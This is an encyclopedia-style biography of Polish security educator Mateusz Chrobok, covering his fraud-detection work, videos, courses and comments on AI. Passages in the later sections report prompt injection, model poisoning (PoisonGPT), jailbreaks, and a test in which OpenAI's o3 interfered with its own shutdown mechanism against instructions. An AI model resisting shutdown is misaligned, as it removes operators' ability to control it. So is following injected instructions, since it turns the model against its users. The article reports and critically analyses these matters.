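# Mateusz Chrobok, Polish cybersecurity practitioner and AI security educator

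## His career in security and fraud detection

Mateusz Chrobok is a Polish cybersecurity specialist who now teaches the public about computer security and artificial intelligence. *Mateusz Chrobok*, his speaker page for the 2026 Infoshare technology conference, describes him as the head of several businesses, the creator of the course platform Uczmnie and a co-creator of AI_Devs, a course on building software with language models (AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from large amounts of text to produce text). Readers interested in AI security will most likely know him from those courses or his Polish YouTube channel. Much of his earlier work used machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, to catch online fraudsters.

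Most of the public information about his career comes from short biographies on conference and company pages, which speakers usually supply themselves. These biographies are the only public source for his work at Samsung. An undated author biography on Fintechna credits him with more than five years of research and development for the company. His profile on Circle, a platform for online communities, adds that he worked on mobile security at Samsung R&D Institute Poland and advised businesses on information security. Neither gives the years or names a project, and none of his biographies mentions what or where he studied.

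Fintechna's biography also lists posts as chief technology officer and chief executive in startups, without naming the startups. mBank (2018), a slide deck presenting a new security service from the Polish bank mBank, confirms one of these posts. It lists Chrobok as CEO of Centrum Bezpieczeństwa Cyfrowego S.A. ("Digital Security Centre"), which owned the Digital Fingerprints brand. The brand's product was behavioural biometrics, which recognises people by how they type, move a mouse or hold a phone. Gust's *Digital Fingerprints*, a company profile on a site for startups and investors, lists the firm as based in Katowice, founded in March 2017, with ten employees. Neither document names a founder, so it is unclear whether Chrobok also founded the company.

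mBank began piloting the service on 12 December 2018. It offered places to 50,000 volunteers, said the tests might run until the end of 2019, and called the product the first of its kind on the Polish market. The bank also had a financial interest in the company through its investment fund, mAkcelerator.

Five months later, Chrobok (2019) made the general case for the technology in *Continuous Authentication & Behavioural Biometrics*, a ten-minute conference talk. He argued that people eventually lose their passwords or have them cracked, and that fingerprints and retinas never change, so a person whose fingerprint leaks cannot get a new one. Behaviour changes over a lifetime, and a mathematical model can change with it. mBank's slides gave an example of the fingerprint problem, in which a hacker had impersonated a German minister using a publicly available photograph of her hand. The contrast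 between fingerprints and behaviour is arguably a little overstated, because nobody can decide to start typing like someone else, and a stolen behavioural profile would also be awkward to replace. mBank answered that the company would store profiles only as mathematical models from which it could not identify anyone, and that customers could have their data deleted.

The biography printed beside that talk was written later and gives his post as vice-president of innovation at Revelock, another fraud-detection company, formerly called buguroo. Biometric Update's *Buguroo rebrands as Revelock, launches behavioral biometrics platform and advisory board* reported the name change in April 2021, so the biography probably dates from that spring or later. The exact date he left Digital Fingerprints is not on record, but he no longer ran it by 30 May 2022, when the Polish credit bureau BIK bought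 the company from mBank's fund. mBank's *Credit Information Bureau BIK invests in mAccelerator fintech* quotes a different CEO, Krzysztof Raczyński. BIK now offers the company's technology to banks as a shared platform.

His next known employer was Nethone, a Warsaw company founded in 2016 that sells fraud prevention to online shops and financial institutions. A 2024 speaker biography, Infoshare's *Mateusz Chrobok*, gives his title there as Head of Fraud Intelligence. Fraud intelligence is the study of how online fraudsters work, done to improve the systems that detect them. Fintechna's biography gives him the same title at Mangopay, which provides payment services to online marketplaces. The two may well be the same job, because Mangopay (2022) announced on 29 November of that year that it was acquiring Nethone, which would continue as a standalone business. The 2024 biography also lists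 him as Security Officer at Air Space Intelligence, an aviation software company, and mentions his support for startups in security, AI and software-defined radio (radio equipment that uses software for functions once built into circuits). The 2026 biography lists none of these posts, which suggests that he has left them.

### How a bank can spot a thief who has the right password

A password check happens only once, at login, so anyone who passes it has full access to the account, whether or not they own it. mBank's slides list the attacks that exploit this: theft of login details, theft of a session (taking over a connection the customer has already opened), and attacks in which the criminal operates between the customer and the bank or inside the customer's browser. Behavioural biometrics is meant to help by continuing to check the user until the session ends.

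Once a customer consents, code inside the bank's website records the rhythm of their typing and the way they move the mouse, scroll and use the touchpad. It does not record what they do on the site. The system builds a profile of the customer from a number of ordinary sessions, then compares each new session with that profile.

What happens after the comparison is clearest from another bank. Kępińska and Chmielewski (2023), in *Wdrożenie weryfikacji behawioralnej w Moim ING*, described how ING Bank Śląski, which began working with Digital Fingerprints in November 2018, uses the result. The bank sends the behavioural data to an outside engine under an anonymised customer number, and the engine returns a score. That score doesn't decide anything alone. It goes into a risk engine, which combines it with the details of the transfer, data that identify the device, the customer's other recent operations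 and any earlier warnings. (The slides define the score as a degree of match with the profile, but in the uses they describe a high score is the suspicious one, and that is the sense here.)

In a made-up example, a customer usually leaves 180 milliseconds between keystrokes, give or take 20, and moves the mouse at 600 pixels a second, give or take 100. For each habit, the system measures how far a new session is from the customer's usual value and divides that difference by the usual variation (20 or 100). It averages the two results to get a score, and the bank treats any score above 2 as suspicious.

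| Session | Typing gap | Mouse speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, ordinary day | 190 ms (0.5 away) | 650 px/s (0.5 away) | 0.5 |
| Thief with the password | 120 ms (3 away) | 900 px/s (3 away) | 3 |
| Owner with a bandaged finger | 240 ms (3 away) | 400 px/s (2 away) | 2.5 |

The thief scores above the threshold despite typing the right password. If the same session includes a large transfer to a new recipient from an unfamiliar device, the risk engine can justifiably hold the payment. The owner with the bandaged finger also scores above the threshold, but if she is paying her usual rent from her usual laptop, the other signals should outweigh the score and let the payment through. At ING, a low score also reduces the risk rating of a payment that would otherwise look alarming, such as a big transfer from a new phone.

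### False alarms and explainable AI

Cases like the bandaged finger matter because honest sessions vastly outnumber thefts. In a hypothetical million sessions, 100 of them by thieves, a system that flagged 90% of the thieves and 1% of the honest customers would catch 90 thieves and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so a bank that blocked every flagged session would mostly lock out its own customers.

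Kępińska and Chmielewski reported "many" false positives (false alarms) at ING, some of them caused by relatives sharing a login. Between March and August 2023, they counted about 71,000 to 136,000 events above the threshold each month. In *Beyond fingerprints*, written for the security-testing firm Securitum, Lewczak (2023) judged that such systems were not yet reliable enough to intervene directly in what users do. ING treats the score as one signal among several, which fits that judgement.

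ING reports that customers who consented to behavioural biometrics fell victim to fraud about eight times less often than those who didn't. This is encouraging, but people who opt in to a security feature may be more careful to begin with. Customers also often consent only after they have been defrauded, which biases the comparison somewhat in the other direction. Only about 27% of active users had consented. The bank found that the phrase "behavioural biometrics" put people off, and that "additional protection against cyber-fraudsters" worked better.

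The same slides include a more direct test, the share of frauds against customers with the system switched on in which the score was above the threshold. That share was zero in the spring of 2023, then about 36% in June, 75% in July and 40% in August. The jumps suggest that each percentage is based on few cases, so no single month is strong evidence. Even so, the system evidently missed many frauds. One plausible reason is that fraudsters often persuade victims to make the transfer themselves, in which case the real customer is at the keyboard and the profile has no impostor to detect. All these figures date from after Chrobok's time as CEO, so they are evidence about the technology he helped bring to market, not about his own work on it.

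False alarms also give people in this field a practical reason to care about explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. In the illustration, anyone can see that the score of 2.5 came from slow typing and a slow mouse, and a phone call to the customer would settle the matter. But Nethone's software examines more than 5,000 attributes of every session, according to GRC Outlook's *MANGOPAY and Nethone*, and no analyst can tell from the score alone which of them produced it. Someone still has to decide whether to release the payment, answer an angry customer, and correct the system. Kępińska and Chmielewski call feedback to the scoring engine critical for reducing false positives, and good feedback is easier to give if the analyst knows what raised the score.

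Nethone made explainability a selling point while Mangopay owned it. About-Fraud's *Nethone*, a vendor profile, advertises a "transparent decision engine" that explains the logic behind its recommendations and lets clients control the models and rules. Hubert Rachwalski, then the company's CEO, told GRC Outlook that false alarms about good users were one of the industry's major problems, and blamed inaccurate decision logic. These are a seller's claims, given without any measure of how accurately the explanations describe what the model does.

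Fintechna's biography of Chrobok lists explainable AI among his specialities, alongside behavioural biometrics and ethical data processing. In the description of his podcast, *Mateusz Chrobok*, he gives a reason for his interest that is broader than fraud, which is that explainable methods could change how people adopt AI in everyday life. It is natural to infer that his years in fraud detection led him to this interest.

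### Fraud as a business

Chrobok described how fraudsters think in SiGMA News' *Winning the war against fraud, advice from experts*, an article for the online gambling industry from his time at Mangopay. Fraudsters, he said, "are always looking for weak links", and they are smart, organised and motivated by money. Gambling sites attract them because some check identities lightly and sign up new players quickly. Testers first probe for a gap. Once they find one, fraudsters automate the attack and spread it across thousands of devices, many of them virtual, with varied internet addresses to avoid detection.

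A defence against fraud for profit doesn't have to be perfect if it makes an attack cost more than it brings in. "If it's too expensive to defraud you, they'll move on to your competition," Chrobok told SiGMA News. This is sensible advice for a single company, and it came from someone whose employer sold the defences. It is less reassuring for the industry as a whole, since a fraudster who moves on to a competitor is still stealing from someone. The argument also depends on attacks staying expensive. Chrobok said that Mangopay used behavioural biometrics to tell real interactions from automated ones, but he also listed imitating human behaviour among the fraudsters' techniques. If convincing imitation becomes cheaper, such checks will add less to the cost of an attack.

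## The YouTube channel, podcasts and courses

Chrobok built up his teaching while still working in fraud detection. Infoshare's 2024 biography dates his media company, MC Media, to 2021 and lists it alongside his job at Nethone. The company mainly makes videos, such as explainers and webinars that present complex products in simple terms. This suggests it also has commercial clients, though the biography names none.

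His YouTube channel had over 110,000 subscribers in 2024. By 2026, Infoshare put the number at over 170,000. Both figures probably come from Chrobok himself, but YouTube displays subscriber counts publicly, so an exaggeration would be easy to catch. Circle's profile, on a page he joined in August 2026, lists more than 42,000 followers without naming a platform. That figure presumably counts something other than YouTube subscribers, perhaps a mailing list or a social media account.

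He also has a Polish podcast, which seems to carry the same material as the channel. Many of its episodes are tagged "shorts", YouTube's name for very brief videos. My Podcast Data, a podcast statistics site, recorded it at number 44 on Apple's British chart for technology news on 20 July 2025 and at number 45 on the German one on 28 May. Both times it fell over the next two days. Its listeners in those countries were probably Polish speakers living abroad.

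### Short news and long explanations

The episodes come in two lengths. Of ten from January 2025 whose lengths are listed on My Podcast Data, eight last a minute or less. Each of these covers one news story or question, such as a ransomware attack on the company Eurocert or whether open Wi-Fi can ever be safe, and has little time to explain why something happened. The notes usually include a link or two.

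Chrobok does his explaining in the long episodes, which tend to come out on Sundays and mostly last between 15 and 35 minutes. On 19 January 2025 he told the story of the hackers who tried to steal almost a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank through SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. A week later he covered a leak of location data from Volkswagen cars. His source was a talk that a hacker and an investigative journalist had given at a hacker congress in Germany, in German, which many of his Polish viewers could not have followed. After the next congress, he listed 18 of its talks in the notes to one episode, and a week after that he answered 28 audience questions in about 17 minutes.

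Most long episodes end with a part called "Co Robić i Jak Żyć?" ("What to do and how to live?"), in which he explains how viewers can protect themselves. It took up the last three minutes of the Bangladesh episode and the last two of the Volkswagen one.

Chrobok also publishes a list of sources for long episodes. For a 47-minute episode on why people should avoid the messaging app Telegram, he listed 25 links, including a cryptographic analysis of the app, Telegram's own FAQ and a report from the Russian state news agency RIA. This is more than most video presenters offer, but the list doesn't match sources to claims, so a viewer who wants to check a claim has to work out which link is meant to support it.

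### The ByBit episode

The episode of 9 March 2025 illustrates how Chrobok handles a technical subject. Just over two weeks earlier, hackers had stolen about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency Ether from the exchange ByBit. He discussed the theft for a little over 34 minutes with Łukasz Mikuła of Monethic, a company that specialises in cryptocurrency security.

He put the chapters in the order a beginner needs. An early one covers types of wallet. A wallet holds the secret keys that authorise payments. A "hot" wallet is connected to the internet, while a "cold" one keeps its keys offline. That should make a cold wallet much harder to rob, but ByBit lost the money from one. The next chapter explains "multisig" (multi-signature) wallets, which release money only when several people have signed. Chrobok then covers Safe{Wallet}, the multisig software ByBit used, and then the attack.

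Without those chapters the theft would be hard to understand, because ByBit had the right precautions. If three managers must all approve a transfer, a thief who steals one manager's key gets nothing. But if all three check the transfer on the same web page, and the thief has altered that page, they can approve the theft while seeing what looks like a routine payment. This is broadly what happened at ByBit, where the attackers had tampered with the Safe{Wallet} interface.

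The chapter on the attack lasts about four and a half minutes. The longest chapter, at almost six minutes, covers how thieves launder stolen cryptocurrency and whether anyone can recover it, perhaps reflecting the presenter's work on fraud. Later chapters cover the North Korea-linked hacking group Lazarus, rewards for outside help, and regulation.

The notes list 17 sources, besides links to Mikuła and his company. Most are news reports, and the others include the blockchain-analysis company Elliptic, a post by Safe and two introductory articles on wallets. Mikuła's company sells protection against this kind of attack, so he had some commercial interest in the subject, as expert guests on security programmes often do. The chapter list doesn't include the usual closing advice, which seems reasonable because few viewers run a cryptocurrency exchange.

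### The English-language version

An English version of the ByBit episode came out on 11 April 2025 in *The MattChrobok’s Podcast*, Chrobok's podcast for an international audience. He published a batch of items there that day, including pieces on the end of Skype and on spyware in Serbia. Several were English versions of Polish items from March. The month's delay made the one-minute news items rather stale, though it mattered little for the explanation of how multisig wallets work. The podcast's description, in which Chrobok promises "not to hack your fridge", is jokier than the Polish one.

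At first Chrobok translated both long and short episodes for the English podcast. In April and May 2025 he published a 23-minute episode on the Russian hacking group APT29, a 17-minute one on whether employers can read their staff's internet traffic, and the Telegram episode. In July and August he published only episodes of one or two minutes. He published longer ones again in December and January. As of 28 August 2026, the newest episode was from 11 February, so he seems to have stopped the podcast or at least paused it for more than six months.

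### Uczmnie

Uczmnie ("teach me") is a platform for people who want to study a subject in order. Circle's *Uczmnie*, a listing for the platform, describes Polish-language video courses that range from single lessons to multi-part trainings. The subjects include secure communication, phone security, the safe use of AI, computer vision (software that interprets images), setting up a home server, and DNS, the system that translates website names into computers' numerical addresses. The platform also offers e-books on ethical hacking and on prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for language models. Students get a newsletter and two months in a closed support group.

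The courses are meant for parents, small business owners, ordinary internet users and professionals who want security skills. A parent worried about a child's phone has little use for a home server, and a professional will probably find a lesson on common scams too easy, so selling separate courses instead of one long programme is sensible. The results advertised in the listing include being able to spot common scams and secure a home network confidently. These are the seller's claims, and there is no public test of whether students fall for fewer scams afterwards.

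Chrobok also asks his audience to pass on what they learn. In a Christmas message in 2025, he and the Uczmnie team told viewers that each of them could be the "guardian angel" of their home, and urged them to warn their relatives about online threats. This makes sense because the people most at risk from scams are often not the ones watching videos about them.

### AI_Devs

AI_Devs is for people who build software. The instructors for the third edition were Adam Gospodarczyk, Jakub Mrugalski and Chrobok, according to a participant's collection of solutions (Fajkowsky, 2024, *AIDevs.pl Repository*). Gospodarczyk co-founded EasyCart, and Mrugalski writes the newsletter UNKNOW NEWS and works as a trainer for the security firm Niebezpiecznik, according to another participant (Krystkowiakk, *AIDevs.pl Repository*).

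The third edition ran in autumn 2024. In March 2025, Chrobok was advertising "AI_Devs3: Reloaded", apparently a rerun, and a fourth edition had started by April 2026. Participants' accounts don't include the price or the number of people who enrolled.

The best description of the course is a review of the third edition on the website of the software company The Droids on Roids. The reviewer paid the full price and had no connection with the organisers. After an optional introductory week, the course had 25 lessons, one each working day for five weeks. Almost every lesson ended with a programming task, and participants earned a certificate by solving at least 80% of them. The sample code was in JavaScript, but participants could use any language.

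The course mainly covered AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The basic technique is function calling, in which the programmer gives the model a list of available functions, such as "search the customer database", and describes the inputs each one needs. When a user asks a question, the model picks a function and supplies the inputs. The program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which either answers or picks another function. The course also taught retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model with the question, so that the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Other lessons covered tools for extracting text from web pages, transcribing speech, and monitoring what an AI application does and costs.

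Security is not among the topics in the review or in Fajkowsky and Krystkowiakk's list of key topics. This is a little surprising, because two of the course's three instructors are security specialists and agents that read web pages are exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads and the model follows them against its user's wishes. An agent that can read web pages and send email might, for example, encounter invisible text telling it to forward the user's messages to a stranger. None of these summaries is a full syllabus, so the lessons may well have covered the problem in passing. Security did influence the form of the tasks, which followed the "capture the flag" format used in hacking competitions, where solving a puzzle reveals hidden text that proves the solution.

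The reviewer recommended the course, especially to people interested in practical AI development, and looked forward to the fourth edition. *From Lab Rat to AI Architect*, an article by an IT architect with 17 years' experience in infrastructure, is even more positive and says the five-week course changed how its author approaches problems. Two favorable accounts are weak evidence of a course's quality, since people who drop out or feel disappointed are less likely to write articles about it. Neither account separates Chrobok's contribution from those of the other two instructors.

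It is also unclear what the certificate proves. The reviewer noted that participants could have a language model write the code. In the fourth edition of *AI_devs*, jarsonX openly used OpenAI's coding agent Codex for much of the work, but reviewed the results and made the main decisions. This is arguably the right skill to practise in a course on building with AI, but employers can't take the certificate as proof that its holder can program unaided.

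### Who pays for the teaching

Chrobok's notes and pages show several sources of income but no amounts. Besides the courses, these include Patronite, a Polish site where users support creators by subscription. He was linking to his Patronite page by late December 2025.

He also uses the free episodes to advertise the paid courses. The notes to his episode of 16 March 2025, a collection of AI blunders, open with an invitation to join AI_Devs. The link contains the tag "mcwpadki" (*wpadki* is Polish for "blunders"), which would let the organisers count how many visitors came from that episode. The notes don't mention that he co-created the course, although his regular viewers probably know.

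Sponsorship is harder to establish. In the English notes to an episode from December 2025, Chrobok recommended a server-rental service, tinybox.sh, first in his list of sources. The same month, he interviewed Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET and put a link to another security business, DAGMA, in the same position. He didn't label either link as an advertisement in the notes or say whether he had any connection with the businesses, though he may have done so in the recordings. A written label would still be useful, particularly because he teaches people to ask who is behind what they see online.

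### A talk on the history of authentication

In August 2025 Chrobok spoke to a more specialised audience at DEF CON 33 in Las Vegas. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) calls DEF CON the world's largest annual hacker convention. He spoke in the Crypto & Privacy Village, a section of the convention that community volunteers have run since 2014. ("Crypto" here is short for cryptography, not cryptocurrency.) According to DEF CON's forum, the village is for students, hackers, security professionals, policymakers and the general public.

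He spoke about how authentication, the process by which a computer checks that users are who they claim to be, has changed over the years. He had covered the same subject in a 2019 conference talk and had once run a company to sell an authentication product. He released the half-hour recording on his English podcast in January 2026, with a link to the slides. It was the last long item he published there before he stopped posting new episodes.

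## What he says about AI and its regulation

Chrobok comments on AI mostly in one-minute news items, whose notes are often just a single joke or question. He explains his reasons better in conversation, as in *Mateusz Chrobok on vulnerabilities, frauds, and limitations in cloud cybersecurity*, Lazewski's hour-long interview with him on a technology podcast. The interview is undated, but Chrobok mentions Google's recent announcement of its Gemini 1.5 model, so it probably took place in February 2024 or soon after.

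### AI and the price of fraud

Lazewski asked whether AI might suddenly make a million people in one country fall for an automated attack. Chrobok said that a copy of a bank's website already cost about $50 on criminal marketplaces. For another $3 to $5, a seller would send the victim thousands of emails so that they would miss a warning about a strange login. He expected AI to make such services cheaper and more common, which would raise fraudsters' profits.

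This is sound, but the website was already cheap. If a gang spends $1,000 on a campaign, including $50 on the fake site, a free site cuts its costs by only 5%. AI should matter more where criminals still pay for human time. Chrobok himself gave the example of people who log in to stolen accounts by hand to find out which ones are worth robbing.

He credited OpenAI and Google with using moderation models, which screen for harmful uses, to catch such cases. He worried about open models, which anyone can download, and in particular "uncensored" ones that will answer any question. A criminal who runs an uncensored model at home doesn't need a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. The criminal does give up some quality, since the best downloadable models are some months behind the best commercial ones. Chrobok evidently still had the subject in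 mind in January 2026, when he listed a security company's report on malicious language models among the sources for a question-and-answer episode.

### Poisoned models and who decides what is true

Chrobok also told Lazewski about PoisonGPT, a model that researchers had altered to make a point about trust. It answered normally, except that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. A company could run a model like that and never notice. He added that people could plant false claims on web pages and wait for AI companies to collect them as training data, for example a page calling his host the greatest chief technology officer in the world.

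These attacks differ in difficulty. Someone who alters a model controls what it learns, while someone who plants a web page competes with everything else online. A lie about the moon landing would compete with countless pages that name Neil Armstrong. Almost no pages would contradict a lie about a little-known manager, so the joke is the more realistic case.

When Lazewski asked how ordinary people could protect themselves from misinformation, Chrobok rejected every central authority he considered. He said that governments have their own interests. He thought fact-checkers mostly do a good job, but asked who checks them. Language models, he said, reflect the ethics of the companies that build them, and those ethics differ between countries. He concluded that users have to judge for themselves, though he seemed to accept that this wasn't very realistic.

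He is right that none of these sources is neutral, but it doesn't follow that they are equally unreliable. Chrobok praised fact-checkers for showing their sources, which is a good reason to trust one more than another. Earlier in the interview, he said he follows the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange because very few people can verify encryption systems. Most people are in the same position with most news, so judging for themselves largely means choosing whom to believe.

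Software can still help without deciding what is true, because thousands of accounts pushing the same story at once are suspicious whatever the story says. Chrobok had worked on a project called 404, which collected social media posts and classified them for disinformation. He said that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the project detected thousands of bots spreading stories meant to turn Poles against Ukrainian refugees, with different stories for religious people, women and people worried about money.

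His example of a deepfake (a realistic fake recording made with AI) was weaker. A video had just appeared in which Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, seemed to claim an election victory, and Chrobok wondered who had made it and whether Khan had really wanted to say that. Khan's own party had released it. His supporters were using AI to speak for him, which raises different problems from a forgery by his enemies.

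### The episode on AI failures

On 16 March 2025 Chrobok published an episode on AI blunders. In the notes, just below his advertisement for the AI_Devs course, he jokingly promised AI sceptics examples proving that AI is good for nothing. He sometimes "affectionately" calls these sceptics flat-earthers.

In his strongest examples, Chrobok linked to reports about lawyers in New York and Canada who had submitted court cases invented by a chatbot. The New York lawyers were sanctioned. A language model produces text that resembles its training data, so an invented case with a plausible name and date looks very much like a real one. Expertise doesn't always prevent such errors. In July 2025, Chrobok covered a Retraction Watch report on a Springer Nature machine-learning book that was full of made-up citations.

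The Dublin case is less clear. In 2024, crowds turned up for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. Chrobok linked three reports about it. Euronews wrote in its headline that "thousands" attended an "AI-invented" event, while the BBC reported "hundreds" and a "hoax". In the third report, the creator of the website that had announced the parade says it was a mistake. A person published the announcement without checking it, however much of it AI wrote.

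His sources on the mushroom guides were a Guardian article warning foragers about books that appeared to be AI-written, and a Reddit post whose author said such a book had poisoned their family. A forager who trusts a wrong description can die, but the post is anonymous and hard to check, so it is poor evidence that the poisoning happened.

The Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant, failed in a different way. Humane cut the price after weak sales, and when HP bought the startup's assets for $116 million in February 2025, the pins were about to stop working. This was mainly the failure of a bad product, made worse by its dependence on its maker's servers. The episode's longest chapter, at about three minutes, is on Apple Intelligence, and the matching links are about delays to Siri, which aren't evidence that the technology doesn't work.

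Chrobok earns money from people who want to learn to build with AI, so he has a reason to play down its failures, and calling sceptics flat-earthers makes reasonable doubts sound silly. But he also gave viewers links to evidence of serious failures, even though it could discourage people from taking an AI course. One link was to a report that an American eating-disorder charity had suspended a chatbot for giving harmful advice. Models have improved a great deal since then, but most of these cases called for someone to check the output, and that still applies.

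### Model collapse

Two days before the blunders episode, Chrobok asked whether AI was heading for "habsburgizacja", or Habsburgisation. He linked to two pages from *Nature* and to the Polish Wikipedia article on Charles II, the Habsburg king of Spain whose ancestors had married their own relatives for generations. Researchers call the problem model collapse, and it can happen when developers train a model on text from an earlier model, then train the next one on that model's text, and so on.

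When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in every 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new sentences. On average one of them will mention the disease, but there is about a 37% chance that none will. If none does, the next model never learns that the disease exists, and neither does any model after it. If each model writes 1,000 sentences for the next, the chance that the disease has disappeared rises to about 63% after three rounds and 84% after ten. An illness that appears in half the sentences would almost certainly remain. The models' writing would stay fluent but cover fewer and fewer things.

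The Habsburg comparison explains this well, because inbreeding also reduces variety a little with each generation. The important difference is that an AI company can keep its old data, while the Habsburgs couldn't have children with their distant ancestors. If the original 1,000 sentences stay in the training set, every later model will be trained on at least one mention of the disease. Developers can also filter out bad AI text, or use AI text that a program can check, such as a solution to a maths problem.

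Chrobok sensibly put the idea as a question. AI text has spread across the internet since March 2025, but models have still become much more capable, so there has been no general collapse. Models could still be losing rare knowledge, since a model can improve at mathematics and programming while getting worse at a language with few speakers.

### "Machine Rebellion"

On 29 May 2025 Chrobok published a one-minute item called "Machine Rebellion". "All of us wish to survive - turns out, so do AI models," he wrote. It is tagged with the name of OpenAI's o3 and, judging by the date, refers to a test that Palisade Research had made public a few days earlier. The researchers gave models a series of tasks and warned them that a shutdown was coming. In some runs o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

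At least three explanations are simpler than a wish to survive. Developers train models like o3 partly by rewarding them for solving problems, which may teach them to get past anything that stops them finishing, including an off switch. The model may also have received conflicting instructions, to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and given the first more weight. Or it may have imitated the many stories in its training data about computers that refuse to be switched off.

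If o3 only wanted to finish its tasks, it should leave the mechanism alone when the shutdown comes after the last one, whereas if it wanted to survive, it should resist then too. The behaviour is worrying under any of these explanations, because an operator needs the off switch to work whatever the model's reasons. But the test does not establish a "wish to survive". Chrobok plainly wrote the line for fun, so it would be unfair to treat it as his considered opinion, or as his position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

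Later that year Chrobok covered an experiment in which researchers had language models play Among Us, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Those players win by deceiving the others, so the experiment can show how well models deceive, but not whether they would do it unprompted.

### Agents and the Infoshare talks

AI agents make such questions more practical. Chrobok spent about two minutes on them in the blunders episode, in a chapter about the Chinese agent Manus. He linked to a report that people were reselling Manus invitations for $1,000 or more, and to a project with a similar but ruder name. This was a joke about hype, and the notes contain no advice on using agents safely.

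Jailbreaks and hidden instructions (prompt injection) can also do the most damage in agents, because the model can act on them. In January 2026, Chrobok published a list of talks from the hacker congress in Hamburg, including one about how a jailbreak can lead to the remote takeover of humanoid robots. He listed it in the notes without comment.

His most recent talk at the Infoshare conference, "When AI Does whatever it wants" on 21 May 2026, may have covered some of this. He also spoke there on 23 May 2024, on "Dane i AI" ("Data and AI"), with a subtitle about monetisation, privacy and digital identity. Infoshare gives the titles and half-hour time slots but no summaries, and the titles alone don't establish what he argued.

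### Everyday harms and privacy

"ChatGPT is NOT your doctor!" Chrobok wrote in August 2025, adding that people needed to hear it again and again. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health conversations, and Chrobok joked that ChatGPT had a second opinion. The announcement didn't refute him, because OpenAI's decision to sell a product doesn't show that it is safe. His rule is good for anyone tempted to skip an appointment, because a chatbot can't examine a patient and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. It is too blunt for someone who only wants help understanding a letter from the hospital.

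In June 2025 Chrobok reported that OpenAI had been deleting chats after 30 days but now had to keep them. He tagged the item with the initials of the New York Times, which was suing the company. His summary was a little imprecise, because the 30 days applied only to chats that users had chosen to delete. Either way, users can't rely on the delete button to erase private chats, such as questions about their health.

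Two of his other privacy warnings also exaggerate somewhat. In August 2025 he described Microsoft Recall as a feature that takes screenshots of "absolutely everything you do on your PC". Recall does save regular screenshots so that users can search their past activity, but Microsoft had made it optional by then. In May he summed up Meta's plan to train AI on its users' data as "Train with Meta, whether you want it or not", although Europeans could still object when the item appeared. He still had a point, because many people who never filled in the objection form would be included without having heard of it.

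The Grok scandal of January 2026 involved a more direct harm, because the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised images of real women. Chrobok asked in Polish why AI should have some limits, and the case more or less shows why. He wrote in English that Grok had "decided to strip women", which is also a joke but obscures who was responsible. Users asked for the images and xAI had built a product that supplied them, and a law can hold both of them to account but not a chatbot.

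### European rules

Chrobok wants the EU to be tough on large platforms, but he is wary when it seeks access to private messages. The notes to his episodes on these subjects don't mention the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

Advertising fraud seems to anger him most. He told Lazewski that big platforms had little long-term reason to stop malicious advertisements because they profited from them. In May 2025 he argued that Facebook should be charged with taking part in an organised criminal group, and linked to the EU's rules for very large platforms. In January 2026 he wrote that Meta had "officially admitted" that about 10% of its 2024 income, or $16 billion, came from fraud-related advertisements, and he mocked the complaint that the EU suffocates innovation.

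The figure supports his argument about incentives, but "officially admitted" is wrong. The Reuters investigation he linked to attributes its findings to the company's internal documents, which are not a public admission. The link ends in a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, so he or a colleague apparently used the chatbot to find the article, which is fine if someone then reads it closely.

Chat Control is the popular name for a 2022 European Commission proposal to make online services detect child sexual abuse material. Chrobok opened the English notes to his episode on it by claiming that the EU would spy on everyone's conversations, then asked whether this was true and said there were many myths about the subject. He called Chat Control a law, though it was still a proposal.

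The main difficulty is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. To scan such a message, software has to inspect it on the sender's phone before encryption or on the recipient's phone after decryption. Finding known images is fairly simple, because the software can compare each file with a list. The proposal also covered new images and attempts to groom children, which are on no list, so detecting them would rely on a machine-learning system's estimates. False alarms would be a problem, as in fraud detection, since even one mistake per million messages would lead to 10,000 innocent messages being reported for every 10 billion sent.

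He spent about two and a half minutes on the arguments in favour and about five on privacy. His sources include the proposal itself, a statement from Poland's digital ministry, a campaign against the proposal, the website of its prominent opponent Patrick Breyer and a paper by the messaging app Signal, but nothing from a child-protection organisation. Viewers therefore got a well-sourced case against scanning and less explanation of why people support it. In a follow-up he reported that the plan was off "at least for a while". His caution was appropriate, since the proposal had come back before.

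He has been friendlier to the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open their products to competitors. In the interview with Lazewski, he looked forward to seeing iPhone owners install apps from outside Apple's store. He also accepted that a closed system keeps some ordinary users safe, and worried that Apple's financial conditions might let in rich but malicious companies. He wanted to compare malware figures for iPhones and Android phones a year later.

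Chrobok discussed the act again in December 2025, after the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. He said at the start of his notes that the EU had invited him as a "Digital Ambassador", and that this had let him ask the questions whose answers he was sharing. The sources he listed cover easier switching between iPhones and Android phones, which the EU calls proof that the act is working, but include no malware figures. Apple and Google may have had their own reasons to cooperate, so the EU's claim alone doesn't establish what caused the change.

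The EU had given Chrobok access once before. He said in an episode released in English in April 2025 that he had been a guest at the European Parliament in Strasbourg for a session on security and defence. The episode covered disinformation by foreign states, and he spent about 13 of its roughly 30 minutes on how to fight it. Two of his four sources came from the EU's diplomatic service and two from research organisations. Using the EU sources is somewhat at odds with what he had told Lazewski about governments being biased.

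Invitations like these can make a commentator kinder to the host, even if nobody asks for it. Chrobok disclosed both, which he didn't do for AI_Devs in the blunders episode, and his criticism of Chat Control came out in English between the episodes about the two trips. He hadn't become a spokesman for the EU, but viewers should probably get a second opinion on how well the Digital Markets Act is working.
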